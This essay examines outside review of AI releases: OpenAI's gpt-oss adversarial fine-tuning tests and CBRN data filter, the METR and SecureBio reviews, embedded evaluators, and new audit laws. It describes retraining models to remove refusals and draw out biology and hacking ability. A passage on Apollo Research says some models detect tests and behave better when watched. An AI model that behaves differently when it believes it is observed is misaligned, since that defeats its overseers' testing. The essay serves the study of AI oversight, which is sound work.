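The only check that Wallace and colleagues published on the pretraining data compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After both models were given the same training to stop them refusing requests, they performed about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues conclude that halving the biology data had no substantial effect. They suggest that attackers might also gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text, but report no experiment that tested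 this.

A reviewer can learn little about the CBRN filter from this comparison. It concerns halving certain datasets, which does not remove facts that appear in many documents. The two models may also have differed in other ways that affect their performance in biology. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have needed a version of gpt-oss trained without it.

### The outside review and its recommendations

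OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method for these attacks. It gave them an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the fine-tuning data and tests, and held a one-hour question session with the researchers. According to METR, which reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement, the material also included transcripts from tests on a retrained o4-mini. The preliminary results the reviewers saw were for that model. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments with the reviewers' recommendations in mind.

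OpenAI also required their recommendations to concern additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and to be achievable within 14 business days with data that OpenAI could obtain.

Even within those limits, the review improved the tests. METR noticed that o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find errors in laboratory protocols, so the result on that test might determine whether a later model counted as High. METR asked for checks on ProtocolQA and for training data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance, trained the model on protocols with deliberate errors, and wrote a new test from protocols that were not available online.

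In the model card, OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and says that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labelled highly urgent. It gives its reasons for not adopting the other three:

- **Giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, in every test.** OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little further gain.
- **Dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High risk, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly.** OpenAI thought this would leave a major gap.
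- **Measuring how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse.** OpenAI replied that closed models already answered most of the harmless stand-in questions used in its tests.

METR made 17 recommendations. It writes that OpenAI counted nine of them as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight.

| Type of recommendation | Adopted, by METR's count | Urgent ones adopted |
|---|---|---|
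| Drawing out dangerous abilities | 5 of 7 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 | None made |
| Other information | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 8 of 17 | 5 of 6 |

The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model High risk. OpenAI lists this among the changes it made, but METR considers the request only partly met because OpenAI had not published clear criteria or the reasons for them. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had preset internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

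The overall totals are also inconsistent. If 17 of OpenAI's 22 recommendations came from METR, the other two reviewers made only five. But METR marked just six of its own as urgent, which leaves six urgent recommendations to come from those five. OpenAI may have merged some recommendations or changed their urgency, but neither organisation explains the difference. A numbered list showing who made each recommendation, how urgent it was and what the developer did about it would prevent this confusion. METR's table also shows a difference that the totals don't, which is that OpenAI adopted most of METR's advice on drawing out abilities but only a third of the additional tests METR asked for.

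### SecureBio's tests and the limits of the review

SecureBio also tested the model directly. Its tests included standard benchmarks, long biological design problems, tasks in which the model used tools, and manual red-teaming. According to the model card, the retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open Chinese model that had not been retrained for the comparison, but was less reliable and thorough than o3.

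Wallace and colleagues report only four automated benchmarks, on which the retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In the model card, o3 looks stronger, possibly because the card covers more kinds of testing. Two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them itself, so its conclusion about the latest open models is based on its own tests.

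Neither OpenAI's nor METR's list of the material given to the reviewers mentions the pretraining data, the CBRN filter, its error rates or any sample of removed documents. The review therefore validated, at most, OpenAI's method for estimating what a well-equipped attacker could get from the model, and not the filter. METR also says it did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

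That may have been the right priority for the release decision. If a model stays below the danger threshold after a strong attack, it matters less whether the filter or an unrelated weakness in the model kept it there. The cause becomes important if the developer wants to credit the filter or rely on it for a more capable model.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has published the kind of comparison that is missing for gpt-oss. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures.

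The 9.5-point difference combines the effects of both measures, so it doesn't show what filtering achieved by itself. K3.1 Pro also scored higher than its predecessor, so hacking ability still grew from one release to the next. Nobody outside the company had verified the results when the article appeared. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the difference an attacker could remove by retraining. Suitable training data may be easier to find for hacking than for biology, since Wallace and colleagues trained their cybersecurity version of gpt-oss on challenges from public competitions.

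The American developer Thinking Machines released its open-weight Inkling models in 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes safety testing, research into separating dangerous abilities from general intelligence, and releases in stages. Staged release could help test filters, because outsiders could try to retrain a model before its parameters become public. A developer that wants to justify open release by citing its filter could give these outsiders the model, two smaller models (one filtered and one unfiltered), and secure access to the removed documents. It could then publish how much of the missing knowledge they restored and the resources they used.

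## Keeping outside reviewers independent

An outsider who retrains a model before its release has to get the model from the developer, and may also need the developer's money and permission to publish. Each of these gives the developer some influence over the result, even if everyone is honest. Most reviewers are independent in some ways and not in others, so narrow questions that a contract or published disclosure can answer are more useful than asking whether a reviewer "is independent".

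### Seven questions about METR's gpt-oss review

METR's statement about its review of gpt-oss answers most of these questions. The answers on money come from what METR has disclosed elsewhere.

| Question | Why it matters | METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | A developer can pass over the firm most likely to find fault | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | A firm may soften its report to win the next contract | METR takes no fees from AI companies, but doesn't pay for all the computing it uses |
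| Who sets the scope? | The reviewer may never look at the weakest part | OpenAI |
| Who controls access and time? | A rushed reviewer finds less | OpenAI |
| Who approves publication? | A developer can delay or trim bad news | OpenAI, under a nondisclosure agreement |
| Who owns the records? | Nobody can recheck results that the reviewer couldn't keep | Not stated, but OpenAI treats its drafts as confidential |
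| Does the reviewer also sell the developer tools or advice? | A harsh report could cost it other business | No |

The scope of the review probably restricted METR more than money did. OpenAI's limit of 14 business days for carrying out a recommendation made sense if OpenAI wanted advice it could use before the launch, but the limit excluded any problem that would take a month to fix. That limit alone would probably have ruled out training an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison.

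OpenAI also narrowed the scope of METR's review in less obvious ways. METR writes that an earlier version of OpenAI's guidelines invited recommendations about safeguards, but the final version did not. OpenAI didn't ask METR whether gpt-oss would be dangerous if someone with more resources than the attacker OpenAI had imagined retrained it. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. OpenAI asked whether its reasons for its danger thresholds were clear, but not whether they were right.

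The nondisclosure agreement required METR to send its statement to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove one passage, which mentioned differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. METR did so and says the approval process did not change its conclusions. METR's report on GPT-5 had gone through a similar process.

The deleted passage was about OpenAI's criteria for calling a model High risk, the subject of the only urgent recommendation that METR considered not fully met. Losing one passage is a small concession for access to unpublished work, but readers can't tell what OpenAI changed between the draft and the published paper, or whether the change mattered. They know about the deletion only because METR disclosed it, and a less careful reviewer might not have.

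### Commercial contracts and unpaid reviews

A developer that pays for a review can get specialists when it needs them and hold them to a delivery date. According to a summary of its policy by Stan Ventures, OpenAI never ties payment to favourable results and reviews drafts only to keep proprietary or risky information from getting out. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, but the reviewer may still want another contract. A firm that gets half its income from one developer could lose that income if it writes a harsh report.

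An unpaid reviewer has no fee to lose, but it needs another source of funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, complained in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that nobody has worked out a viable way to fund evaluators. An unpaid reviewer may also have less time for a long project.

Evaluators who turn down fees can still have personal ties to AI companies. NPR reports that METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company staff. METR has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with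 the companies during their careers. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom campaigns for independent verification, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Excluding everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave too few reviewers.

Neither kind of reviewer has much bargaining power if the developer can release the model without it. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. It could describe these conditions using AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, with questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. Under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The standard can't force a developer to allow more time, but readers can use it to see that the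 reviewer had too little.

### Government institutes

A government institute is publicly funded, so a developer can't influence it by withholding a fee. It may also be able to use secret information in classified areas, where the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may lack data and expertise.

The institutes still depend on developers for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary, so presumably OpenAI could end them. UK AISI has proposed testing models at intervals throughout their lives, for example when a model in training outperforms the previous best model or when a released model gains new tools. An institute can test at these points only if the company tells it when they occur.

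Governments may also want their country's AI companies to do well, and an institute may find it awkward to criticise a company that ministers are praising. CNBC reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". An institute may also keep its findings secret for good security reasons, which leaves the public relying on the company's account of them.

### Embedded evaluators

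An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually with more access than an outside tester gets. Supporters, including evaluators in Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), argue that a test of the final version comes too late because it can miss behaviour that appears during training or internal use.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, wants outsiders to assess the training itself. It argues that an independent reviewer can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, so the developer gains credibility without revealing its secrets. One group of specialists could also do this for several developers, so that each company wouldn't have to build its own team, but only if outside assessment became normal practice across the industry.

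Apollo Research (2026) gives another reason for deeper access. Some models can distinguish a test from real use and may behave better when they detect a test. A model that does this deliberately could pass every test before release and then behave differently. Reviewers who can examine how the model was trained, or its internal calculations, have evidence that doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use.

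Timing matters even more for a data filter, because correcting one after pretraining may mean pretraining the model again. A reviewer who finds a fault before pretraining could save the developer most of that expense.

#### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, which will let them observe training and speak with staff, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work directly.

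Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR found that their press releases about the evaluation did not address this possible conflict of interest. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is big enough to survive losing a client, which a small nonprofit might not be, but a critical report could still damage a business it wants to grow. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would at least avoid the problem of direct payment.

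#### OpenAI's pilots and the training data

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, each organisation gets a different task and different material.

| Organisation | Task | Material it will see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers | Relevant training data, training records, evaluation results and selected models |
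| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, the model's attempts at training tasks and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training | The tests, relevant results, supporting documents and selected models |
| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training by examining models' internals | Not described in detail |

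Embedding can include access to training data, which OpenAI lists with evaluation data among the resources it may provide, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is more than it listed for outside assessors in 2025. But none of the four organisations has the task of checking a pretraining filter. Apollo can see relevant datasets only for the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. All of those claims concern models that try to undermine their developers, so the agreement does not cover whether the biology filter worked.

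OpenAI could add a filter check to a later pilot. The agreement would have to include a claim about the filter, such as the share of hazardous documents it removes, and give the evaluators access to the filter, the raw data and the removed documents. The evaluators could then plant documents that the filter should remove in the raw data before it ran.

The pilots have other limits. According to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*, Apollo had asked for access like an employee's, including to training data. Instead, its six researchers will spend four months at OpenAI and can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though they can suggest people. OpenAI can also withhold material for security, to protect intellectual property or because providing it would be technically impractical, but it has agreed not to conceal information just because it is unfavourable.

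Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential supporting evidence. Apollo may explain how these removals affect what readers can judge. It can publish an employee's statement only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These rules make it harder for OpenAI to hide a finding unnoticed, but readers may still have to accept some conclusions without seeing the evidence.

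Thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The evaluators have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work, and none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR can choose what to investigate within the selected training run, but it had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than review.

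Employees also have to feel able to talk to outside reviewers. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three staff for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an embedded evaluator can learn little from employees who fear for their jobs.

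Embedding also makes capture more likely, where a reviewer comes to share the interests of the company it reviews. Someone who spends months beside a developer's staff may start to see problems as they do, or hope for a job there. The developer may also try to buy the reviewer's organisation. Thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

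### Research that nobody commissioned

Some of the most revealing checks of real training data have come from people no developer had hired. David Thiel found links to abuse images in LAION-5B, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found such images in NudeNet. Thiel could check LAION-5B because it was public, and LAION did not choose him, set his scope or approve his report.

Uninvited researchers can examine much less of a closed model. They can test the released product, but the company may close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, or threaten to sue. In their 2024 paper on safe harbours, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against people who do good-faith safety research, or suspend their accounts for it.

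Companies have reason to be wary of such promises, since an attacker can claim to be a researcher. But if the company alone decides who counts as acting in good faith, it is again selecting its reviewers. An outside panel could decide instead, with published rules about reporting dangerous findings privately first. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so it would not legalise testing a model for child sexual abuse material. The promise doesn't give researchers any training data either, so for closed models, uninvited research complements a commissioned filter check but can't replace it.

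### Accredited auditors and the new rules

Under accreditation, someone other than the developer decides who is qualified to audit. This accreditor can set common rules on conflicts of interest and exclude firms that break them. But accrediting more firms doesn't create more experts, and a qualified auditor can still miss a bad filter that the audit doesn't cover. The five main texts on outside review contain little about training data.

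| Text | Is it binding? | When does it apply? | What would outsiders examine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers | From 1 January 2028 | Compliance with rules on safety frameworks and reports |
| California AB 1405 | Yes, for auditors | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | Whatever a covered audit includes |
| California SB 813 | No, developers take part voluntarily | State agency must act by 1 January 2028 | Risks from AI systems and models |
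| EU code of practice | Only for developers that choose to sign | The underlying duties began in August 2025 | Models that pose systemic risks |
| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Safety practices |

#### Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had laws on these developers' safety practices, but neither requires an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

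The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an annual audit of developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. It's unclear whether these rules would exclude an auditor that also sells the developer advice.

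The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. For security, the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict taking notes or keeping copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as security and confidentiality allow. The report must list the people who did the audit, their methods and any conflicts of interest.

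The Act's audit provisions don't mention training data, but an auditor might still examine it, because large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer's framework includes filtering out hazardous biology, the auditor would have reason to check that the developer did so. A promise of 95 per cent recall would give the auditor something definite to measure, whereas a developer that promised only to "filter harmful content" could comply with a poor filter. If the framework didn't mention filtering, the auditor might have no reason to look at it.

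The Act's definition of catastrophic risk could limit this further, because it excludes information a model provides if that information is already publicly available in much the same form from another source. Much of the scientific literature that a biology filter removes is public, so a developer might argue that the Act doesn't cover it. An auditor could reply that a model can also combine papers and help a novice apply them.

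Audits also create legal risks for developers. Cooley warns that audit reports may guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to audits. A developer that fears a lawsuit may share less than the auditor needs.

#### California

California has passed rules for AI auditors but does not generally require developers to hire one. The state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official summary of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a covered audit. When legislators considered an earlier version in 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee said the registry would provide oversight in case a future law required audits.

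AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rule is broader than the one in Illinois. An auditor can't take a covered audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A firm that ran a joint business with the developer would probably struggle to meet this standard. Auditors also can't seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit.

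SB 813 requires a state agency to take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and regulate independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. State selection could weaken developers' control over who reviews them, but only for developers that choose to take part. The official summaries of AB 1405 and SB 813 don't mention training data.

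#### The EU code and the White House accord

Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they don't have to sign it. Those that sign commit to outside evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions, including one for developers that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. NPR describes the European position as a recommendation to use outside evaluators, not a requirement. The separate EU rules on publishing summaries of training data don't require an outside check of data filters.

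In the White House accord, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR's account doesn't mention training data or who should select the evaluator. OpenAI has cited the accord as one reason for its November pilots, so the promise may have had some effect. But a company can choose a narrow assessment and still claim to have kept its promise.

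### What to put in the contract

Until binding rules apply, the contract is the main protection for a reviewer's independence. The following clauses deal with failures that have already occurred or that current terms allow:

- **The scope names the claim, the filter version, the datasets and the model versions.** This prevents a developer from presenting a review of its fine-tuning method, like METR's for gpt-oss, as a check of its training-data filter.
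- **The fee is fixed, and the developer pays it whatever the reviewer finds.** The reviewer then can't lose payment for the current job by reporting a serious fault.
- **The reviewer declares its other business with the developer, its funding and its close personal ties, and doesn't assess its own work.** Readers then don't have to discover a joint business from news reports, and the people who wrote a filter's definition don't end up grading it.
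- **The agreed testing days start when access works, and lost days extend the deadline.** SecureBio's five days with Astra could not then have become four.
- **The reviewer can ask to speak to anyone who worked on the filter or model, and the developer can't punish staff for answering questions within the scope.** The report lists any refusals. This keeps the developer from steering the reviewer towards a few chosen employees without readers knowing.
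- **The developer has a fixed number of days to request redactions, and only on grounds listed in the contract.** The report marks each redaction and gives the reason. A developer then can't delay an unwelcome report indefinitely or remove a passage without any trace.
- **The reviewer keeps a secure copy of its code, results and logs, and the developer may not train on the reviewer's private test questions.** The first part protects against the kind of loss that the *New York Times*'s experts suffered at OpenAI. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*, point out that evaluators need secrecy too, because a test loses its value once the developer has seen the questions.
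- **The tester keeps a dated record of the settings for every run, and tells the developer about any serious fault in a test environment it used, even if the fault came to light in another customer's test.** The developer can also ask which of its past runs the fault affected. SC Media recommends these terms after failures in which models reached real systems from supposedly isolated tests. Without them, a developer might never learn that its own test had used the same faulty settings.
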